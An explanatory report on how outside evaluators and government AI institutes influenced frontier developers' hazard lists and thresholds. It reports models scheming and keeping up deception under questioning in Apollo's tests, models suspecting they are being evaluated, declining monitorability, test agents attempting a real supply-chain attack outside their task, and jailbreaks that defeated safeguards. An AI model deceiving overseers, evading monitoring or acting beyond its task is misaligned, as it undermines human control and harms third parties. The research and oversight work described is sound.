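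ARC Evals also tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude, and that summer it published a fuller study, in which four simple AI agents attempted 12 tasks and completed only the easiest. Anthropic's first framework followed in September and included autonomous replication as one of its thresholds. It required stronger safeguards for any model that succeeded at half of a set of related tasks.

This is probably the clearest case of an independent evaluator widening the list of hazards a developer tracks. ARC Evals had turned a speculative danger into something a company could test for, and had already tried the test on Anthropic's model. Anthropic could not have copied the entry from another developer's framework, because none existed. However, people at Anthropic had long shared the underlying worry about AI systems that escape human control. They might have listed some version of the hazard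 anyway, and ARC Evals's main contribution may have been the test.

In October 2024, after 13 months, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic had decided that replication at the level it first considered didn't justify those safeguards. It described the original threshold as "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. OpenAI demoted the hazard six months after Anthropic's change because it considered the threat model immature. When METR compared the main threat models in 12 developers' frameworks in December 2025, it listed autonomous replication only for Magic.

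The evaluators worked out how to measure replication before anyone had convincingly explained how it would lead to a catastrophe. Having a test was enough for Anthropic to list the hazard in 2023, when it needed thresholds quickly, but the test alone didn't justify keeping it on the list.

### Automated AI research

In the same October 2024 revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. It feared that progress would become too fast and unpredictable for the company to assess new risks in time. It also thought that the ability to automate AI research might be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields.

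The following month, METR published RE-Bench, a comparison of AI agents with human researchers. It recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making code run faster. Agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried the same problems. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents when each side had a total of 32 hours across several attempts.

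The AI agents of 2024 worked very quickly but gained much less than people did from extra time. A company that ran only the short version of the test could have concluded that its model already outperformed human researchers. The test helped developers measure the hazard, but it can't explain why they listed it, since all three had done so before METR published. METR might have influenced them privately before then, as it was already working with some of them, but none of the three attributes its decision to METR's advice.

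Anthropic has since changed what counts as crossing the threshold several times.

| Policy version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | a model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
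| July 2026 | models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due to automation |

The doubling in the July version is more demanding than it sounds. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Fitting two such years of progress into one would mean an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal progress in a single year.

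To double the overall pace of AI progress, researchers would have to become more than twice as productive, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to make researchers roughly four to nine times as productive to double the pace at first, and perhaps ten times to sustain it as the easier discoveries run out. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and the estimate depends on a very simple economic model. Even if it is too high by half, a company could rely heavily on AI to do its research well before it crossed the threshold.

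Under the July revision, the threshold also isn't met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. If progress would have halved without AI but stayed level because of it, Anthropic would depend deeply on its models for research and still be below the threshold. The company says it wants to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and attributes the change to issues that came up "in discussion", without saying with whom. METR may have taken part. Two months earlier, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

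### Scheming and sabotage

In December 2024 Apollo published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, which describes six kinds of test run on six leading models. In a typical test, a model was given a goal and then found information suggesting that its developers wanted something else or planned to replace it. The researchers checked whether the model acted openly or tried to get its way by misleading people or interfering with their oversight.

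Five of the six models schemed in at least one test. OpenAI's o1 was the most persistent. When the researchers questioned it after it schemed, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers. In many of the tests, though, the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal very strongly, and most models schemed in only a minority of runs. Some occasionally schemed even without that instruction. The study showed that models could scheme when a situation gave them a reason to, but it did not show how often they would in ordinary use.

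Google DeepMind added a section on deceptive alignment to its framework two months after Apollo's study. The company said it would watch for models that could reason well enough to undermine human control, and proposed automated monitoring of their reasoning as a first safeguard. Apollo had tested one of Google's models, so the company had good reason to read the results. But two months is a short time to draft and approve a new section, and Google's own researchers were already working on the problem. Apollo's study may have made the section easier to justify without being the reason for it.

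OpenAI had a closer relationship with Apollo. It let Apollo test an early o1-series model before release and included the findings in its September 2024 safety report. In April 2025 it listed two related hazards, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, but only as Research Categories. It included loss of control in a list with capability tiers only in the document it wrote for regulators in 2026.

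Anthropic was the last of the three to give the hazard its own heading. In May 2025 it was already describing the danger behind one of its AI research thresholds as models "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage". Its February 2026 rewrite gave sabotage a separate threshold, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The most immediate example is a model that works inside an AI company and could influence how the company trains later models.

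METR helped prepare for this. In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the argument using both the public and the unredacted drafts. Anthropic and METR each revised their texts during the review. This showed that Anthropic could write a risk assessment for sabotage and have an outsider check it, which probably made a formal threshold more practical.

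However, Anthropic does not say so. Neither METR nor Apollo appears in its change log, which covers every version of the policy from 2023 to July 2026.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has had a more visible effect on how Anthropic applies its thresholds. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models, mostly for data analysis.

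On 5 November METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On its main measure, an index that combines many tests, METR estimated that the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

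Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. This is a reasonable worry for this hazard, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same. But the redactions leave the public with METR's judgement and the weaker part of its evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress should obtain the full version.

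The same day, METR published a separate review of what Anthropic had said about the hazard in August. The company's public report had acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR had read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and the company added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed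 the company's early-warning threshold.

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

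This sequence looks like influence, and METR probably did make it harder for Anthropic to keep describing the threshold as still in the future. But the company's private estimate had been close to two since August, so it may have been about to reach the same conclusion anyway. It also based its conclusion mainly on a forecast, whereas METR had measured past progress. In either case, the outsiders affected Anthropic's judgement of whether a listed danger had arrived but did not change the list.

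### External review under Anthropic's 2026 policy

Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports set out the evidence on each hazard in the policy and explain why the company believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic says it is working towards having outsiders review every report, but it has to arrange a full review only in certain cases.

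One is when a report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the AI research threshold, and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that outsiders could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold it to its public mission, asks for one. Anthropic gave the trust this power in April.

Under the first rule, Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the judgement that most needs checking determines whether a check is compulsory. In August the company concluded that it was still below the threshold, so the automatic rule did not apply. Anthropic had given METR access anyway, and METR thought that conclusion might be wrong. The November announcement should settle the matter for future reports, although Anthropic could perhaps argue that its forecast about later models doesn't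 put any current model over the threshold.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and since April the trust has had to approve the choice. Reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. Their income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there.

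The written terms give reviewers generous access. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic may withhold only what it must for legal reasons, though it can give different sections to different reviewers. The reviewers then publish their findings. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise write what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

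Under the policy, reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, say where they disagree with its main claims, and suggest how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also judge whether the redactions were fair. They are not asked whether the report covers the right hazards. A reviewer could still raise that question, because each report must explain how Anthropic chose its threat models, and the reviewer may disagree with the explanation. But the company doesn't have to reply, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, the official in charge of the policy, make the final decision about the report. A reviewer who thought Anthropic should track manipulation, for instance, could say so publicly but would have no further part in the decision.

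METR has also tried choosing the hazard itself. After its first review of Anthropic's work in 2025, it argued that third parties should also make their own assessments, with threat models that might differ from the companies'. A few months later, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in particular the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without the company's permission. All four companies took part, and METR says that, with a few noted exceptions, they redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. A few months before the report, METR had described Meta's framework as covering only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta therefore cooperated in studying a hazard that its framework did not track, which no reviewer can require of Anthropic under Anthropic's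 policy.

### Access, friendships and disagreement

METR depends on the companies much more than they depend on it. Its home page says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided model access and free tokens, the units in which companies measure model use. No law requires most of them to continue. During the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the answer would have been embarrassing. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

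METR also has close personal connections to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague who didn't have the conflict review that person's work. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's rules on relationships are much looser than those for auditors, since they don't mention friends, shared offices or job offers.

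The arrangement has become closer since Gyges wrote. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such teams to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is poor because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove the supervisors.

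Still, METR has repeatedly disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it has been captured. Its March 2026 review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was fairly favourable and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026). Two months later, METR examined the company's case on automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the well-known difficulty people have judging how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) added that the company had relied heavily on non-public evidence. In the November reviews, METR went further and questioned whether Anthropic had classified its models correctly. METR has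 also criticised OpenAI. It and Redwood Research, another research group, found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents.

Some of this criticism probably didn't hurt Anthropic much, since it was about to sell shares to the public in November and few investors would have minded hearing that its models were improving faster than it had admitted. METR has also warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game a review. But the evaluators don't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result, since Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

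Shared offices and friendships may affect what METR chooses to measure more than how honestly it measures. METR, Apollo and the safety staff at Anthropic largely agree that losing control of AI systems is among the gravest dangers, and many of them thought so before taking their current jobs. They disagree, sometimes sharply, about how strong the evidence is and whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's published disputes with Anthropic have mostly been about these questions, not about hazards missing from Anthropic's policy. If the whole group has overlooked a hazard, giving six METR employees desks at Anthropic is unlikely to reveal it.

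## Government AI institutes and joint model testing

Governments, like METR, need the companies' consent to test unreleased models, but they can draw on knowledge that no private evaluator has. Their intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and police forces can tell testers what real attackers are trying to do. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon set up one with the same name. In 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

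The British AI Security Institute says its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It is not a regulator, so developers can ignore its advice.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its publications. In August the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that the American institute would work with the British one to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

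The first joint test, described in US AISI and UK AISI (2024), was of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Anthropic gave the institutes access for a limited period before the release. Staff ran trial versions of their tests, read the results and fixed any prompts or software that were limiting the model's performance. They then ran the full tests and shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release. The public report came out four weeks after the release.

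The institutes tested four domains: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. In biology, the American institute used a public set of questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in most areas, but with tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute withheld its biology results. In software engineering, the model completed 66% of the British tasks, compared with 64% for the version Anthropic had released in June.

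The results on safeguards were the most worrying. In the American test, variants of publicly known jailbreaks got the model to comply with most of the harmful requests. An attack the British institute had developed against the June version worked unchanged on the new one. The institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

In December the institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, 13 days after its release. This time US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered only biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They tested an early version that lacked some of the planned safeguards and had trouble using tools. Their cyber results point in different directions:

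| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| American: 40 problems from hacking competitions | 45% | 35% |
| British: challenges for technical non-experts | 79% | 90% |
| British: challenges for cybersecurity apprentices | 46% | 46% |

Each figure is the share of problems that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. o1 looked like a step forward in hacking in the American results but not in the British ones. This difference is a good reason to have two institutes, but it also shows how much a finding can depend on the choice of tasks.

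Both reports warn readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model is safe or fit for release. The reports cover what the models could do and leave the companies to decide how to respond. OpenAI left the institutes' findings out of its own safety report, the *o1 system card* (2024).

### The test of GPT-5.5

OpenAI was more forthcoming about GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. It gave both institutes a version representative of the one it planned to launch, and another that refused fewer dangerous requests, since refusals can hide what a model can do. OpenAI summarised each institute's findings in its safety report on the model, and the British institute published its own account of the cyber results.

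GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the British institute's expert-level cyber tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The percentages and margins of error match a set of only 21 tasks, which would mean GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. The institute said GPT-5.5's lead over the other models it had tested was within the margin of error.

The institute learned more from a longer exercise, a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps. It estimated that this would take a human expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and only one earlier model had ever completed it. The institute judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help once it had a way in. However, the simulation had no active defenders, and GPT-5.5 failed a separate simulation based on an industrial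 control system.

OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity but not Critical, a level that requires success against hardened targets. The British result fits that rating and gave OpenAI better evidence about where the model stood within a category the company had tracked since 2023.

The institute had a clearer effect on the safeguards. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it sent back for checking had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks its other outside testers had found, but doesn't say whether they blocked the institute's.

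CAISI tested the model's cyber and biological capabilities. Its specialists found that the model's cyber skills, including choosing targets, were only marginally better than those of GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model. For biology, CAISI worked with other parts of the US government on hypothetical scenarios in which experts sought technical help. It found no broad increase in dangerous capability compared with a version of GPT-5 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI's summary doesn't describe the scenarios.

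### New names and priorities

When the British government launched its institute in 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the loss of human control over AI. It abandoned part of that promise on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, when it announced the institute's new name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would prioritise serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

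The institute's research changed less than this suggests. None of the earlier titles on its publication list mentions bias, so it had little work on bias to stop. Since the renaming, it has published work on whether chatbots misinform voters, their tendency to flatter users, and how AI affects workers' productivity, as well as its experiments on persuasion. In the announcement, the government still told developers which subjects it would treat as matters of security.

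The American change probably mattered more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the renamed body to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". His examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and did not include loss of control. A focus on demonstrable risks favours hazards that somebody already knows how to test, much as OpenAI's measurability criterion does. Lutnick also told the body to assess foreign AI systems for security weaknesses and hostile influence.

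The previous administration had given the institute a wider brief. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 divided the hazards among several agencies:

| Hazard | Lead for testing |
|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Department of Energy, through its nuclear security administration |
| Cyber, classified tests | National Security Agency |
| Cyber, biological, chemical and system autonomy, unclassified tests | the AI Safety Institute |

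The memorandum also told the institute to work with the energy and homeland security departments on a plan for classified tests of chemical and biological risks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the memorandum and told officials to review everything done under that order and suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy. Whatever the memorandum's formal status now, parts of the arrangement have continued. The nuclear administration was still working with Anthropic in August 2025, and CAISI was still testing biology with other agencies in 2026. Evidence of continued autonomy testing is harder to find. The American institute tested o1 on AI development in 2024, but OpenAI reports only cyber and biological tests by CAISI for GPT-5.5.

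On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for testing models before and after release, and developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The same day, the British institute announced its own partnership with Microsoft. It covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and research on "societal resilience", which an institute focused strictly on security might have left out.

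Four months later, in September, the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Access resumed after 17 days. Britain has no law that compels companies to share models, so a request from another government was enough to interrupt the tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should depend less on early access and do more to support private testing firms and research on subjects such as tracing what AI agents do.

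### The order of events

Developers had mostly chosen which hazards to track before the institutes tested any models. Anthropic published its first framework before the British institute existed, and OpenAI published its own a month after the institute was founded. The British institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, and by May it was evaluating cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, along with safeguards. Those capabilities are close to OpenAI's first list of hazards, except that they leave out persuasion.

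An innocent explanation for the likeness is that the people who built the institutes came from the same small field. The British institute had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford by February 2024. For the Claude test, the institute adapted just over half of its groups of software and reasoning tasks from METR's, and it relied mostly on METR's estimates of how long the tasks would take a person. Its testers were partly repeating work that outsiders had already persuaded companies to take seriously.

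The table compares the institute's later work with the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Hazard | British institute's publication | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | a set of tests, spring 2025 | on Anthropic's list from 2023; Anthropic and OpenAI had downgraded it by April 2025 |
| Sandbagging | a study of ten ways to detect it, December 2025 | an OpenAI Research Category since April 2025 |
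| Child sexual abuse material | an account of its approach, December 2025 | not a tracked category |
| Fraud | a method for measuring AI's help to criminals, early 2026 | part of Meta's cyber category since February 2025 |

None of these publications came before a developer's decision to add the hazard. The replication tests are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the institute had influence, because OpenAI had objected to the threat model, and a better test does not address that objection.

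The institute may have influenced Anthropic's decision to track sabotage by AI systems, and the evidence here is stronger. In November 2025 the institute published an account of its tests for misaligned behaviour in three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic added its sabotage threshold three months later. But METR had reviewed Anthropic's trial report on sabotage a month before the institute's account appeared, and Anthropic's policy had mentioned the danger since at least May 2025. The institute also held an invitation-only conference for companies and researchers on safety frameworks in late 2024, when many signatories of the Seoul commitments were still writing theirs. The conference could have influenced several companies' lists of hazards, though more by encouraging them to follow existing lists than by adding new hazards.

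Comparing companies gives no more support for the idea that working with government institutes widens the list of hazards a developer tracks. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the American institute from August 2024, while Google had none until May 2026. In that period, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and nuclear weapons. Anthropic added AI research and sabotage but dropped its nuclear threshold. Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment and harmful manipulation but removed its separate entry for autonomy. Lists gained and lost entries with or without an American agreement, though the comparison is rough because the British institute worked with all three companies.

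Voluntary access, which some critics would blame for this, could affect tests of unreleased models, since an institute that raised unwelcome hazards might lose its invitation. It doesn't explain the rest, because anyone can study fraud or flattery with a model already on sale, and the British institute has done so. In the Claude test, it also tried to get the model to help with self-harm, identity theft and illegal sales, using questions it had written in consultation with the Home Office. Its researchers look beyond the companies' lists, but they have no way to make the companies add what they find.

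The security remit matters more, at least in America. An institute told to study demonstrable risks will produce better evidence on biology and hacking each year. That evidence makes it easier for developers to keep those categories and makes the others look speculative.

### The difficulty of monitoring AI agents

The British institute's newest work is on what it calls monitorability, the extent to which an AI model used as a monitor can catch another system doing something wrong. Developers increasingly use such monitors, which read the actions a model takes and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. A problem with monitorability could affect several hazard categories at once.

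*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits to describe how this kind of oversight might weaken. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of these properties were getting worse, some faster than the researchers had expected.

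Testing is harder because models increasingly suspect they are being tested, and a model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently in use. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Apollo had seen a milder form in OpenAI's models, with clear signs of suspicion in 22.1% of its samples from GPT-5.5, 17.3% from an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% from an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex. The tests differ too much to compare all four figures directly.

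The institute had also learned about weak oversight from its own mistake. In August it disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained action outside their task against real people and organisations. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the institute had restricted the agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work. It also based a new test on the accident, and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

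This is the institute's best chance so far to change what developers worry about. Poor monitorability weakens a safeguard that companies rely on against loss of control, such as the automated monitoring of reasoning that Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, so a company would not list it as a separate catastrophe next to biological weapons. A developer that accepted the findings might keep the same list of hazards but require stronger evidence that its monitors work, or set a threshold for how hard a model may be to monitor. The December report is only days old, so it cannot yet have had that effect. The concern also isn't new to the companies, since OpenAI made "undermining safeguards" a Research Category in April 2025 and some of the experts interviewed for the May report worked at frontier developers.

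The institute can also take its findings to people with more power over companies. On 29 November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham read part of the letter to members of Parliament the next day, according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Developers learned little from the letter, because they had listed the automation of AI research as a hazard years earlier and METR had published its evidence from Anthropic that same month. But a prime minister can propose laws, which companies would have to follow if passed, whereas they can decline the institute's advice.

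### What classified knowledge might change

The institutes could have more influence than published tests show. An official who knows how a terrorist group tried to make a weapon could tell a developer that its threat model assumes the wrong attacker. The developer might then change its tests and thresholds without explaining why.

The institutes have access to such knowledge. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency read records of o1's attempts at hacking problems and gave opinions on how the model might perform in real operations. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with the British institute. The public sees least of the testing in biology, where British results were withheld in 2024 and the American scenarios of 2026 were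 not described. Those scenarios concerned help to experts, whereas OpenAI's High threshold concerns people with basic training. If CAISI had found a large effect, the finding might have drawn OpenAI's attention to a different kind of attacker.

There is less evidence that any threat model has changed. OpenAI says it relied largely on the same cyber threat model for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.3-Codex. But it gave more attention to models that search for software flaws on a large scale and chain them together, which it attributes to capability test results. The institutes' tests may have been among those tests, but OpenAI doesn't name any.

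Secrecy also makes the claim too easy to defend, because secret influence would not be visible. Anthropic's nuclear classifier suggests a fairer standard, since the company could credit the agency that helped without revealing a weapon secret. A developer could similarly report that an institute's advice had led it to reconsider who might misuse a model. Officials might sometimes forbid even that, but companies like to be seen working with national security agencies, and OpenAI willingly publicised an embarrassing jailbreak that the British institute had found. If the institutes had often changed OpenAI's threat models, the company would probably have mentioned at least one case.

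## The International AI Safety Report

The British AI Security Institute also supplies staff for a much more public project, the International AI Safety Report. The report reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Governments agreed to support it at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025, and the second followed in February 2026.

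The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is for policymakers, and developers don't have to act on it. It aims to help with what it calls an "evidence dilemma", in which AI models improve quickly but evidence about their harms arrives slowly. A government that acts early may impose rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

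### Authors, nominees and reviewers

More than 30 people write the report, and over 100 experts contribute. Specialists comment on early drafts, and then a group of senior researchers, a panel of government nominees, and reviewers from industry and civil society comment on the combined text. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the report. It does not recommend specific policies.

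For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of the panel. The nominees gave technical feedback but had no control over the content, so governments did not approve the catalogue of hazards. This probably made it easier to include China, which had not signed the ministers' short list of examples at Seoul. China's nominee for the first edition was Yi Zeng, the researcher who had asked for "interoperable" thresholds. The United States also had a nominee for that edition, from its Department of Commerce, but has none on the 2026 list. This absence matters because most frontier developers are American and the Seoul commitments point them to their home government for advice.

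Some of the outsiders who advise developers also worked on the report. Staff from Apollo Research and SaferAI helped write the 2026 edition, and RAND was among its reviewers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both editions, while OpenAI is listed as a reviewer only for the second. The report's catalogue therefore comes partly from the field that had already influenced developers' lists, so any similarity between them is weak evidence that one caused the other.

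### Eight hazards under three headings

The 2026 edition puts four of its eight hazards under malicious use:

- **AI-generated content and criminal activity** covers scams, blackmail, fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.
- **Influence and manipulation** covers political propaganda and deception for money, and also unintended effects, such as a chatbot that reinforces a user's harmful beliefs.
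- **Cyberattacks** include finding software flaws and writing malicious code. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software.
- **Biological and chemical risks** include help with obtaining, making and using weapons.

Two more hazards, reliability challenges and loss of control, are malfunctions. Reliability challenges include invented facts, faulty code and bad medical advice, and they matter more when an AI agent acts before anyone can check its work. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require three conditions: AI systems must be able to undermine control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity. A highly capable model with no access to important systems would meet the first condition and perhaps the second, but not the third.

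The last two hazards are systemic risks, which in this report means risks from the widespread use of AI across society. (EU law uses the term differently.) One is labour market disruption. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but others found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. The other is the risk to human autonomy, people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it. This risk also includes emotional dependence on AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner.

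Bengio and colleagues warn that a hazard's inclusion does not necessarily mean that it is likely, severe or in need of government action.

### How much of the catalogue developers track

The table compares the catalogue with three developers' frameworks as of the end of 2025, based mainly on the 2026 edition's summary of them. "Other policies" marks hazards that OpenAI is known to handle through product rules or ordinary safety tests.

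| Hazard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | other policies | not in framework | not in framework |
| Influence and manipulation | other policies | not in framework | tracked |
| Cyberattacks | tracked | under assessment | tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | tracked | tracked | tracked |
| Reliability | not in framework | not in framework | not in framework |
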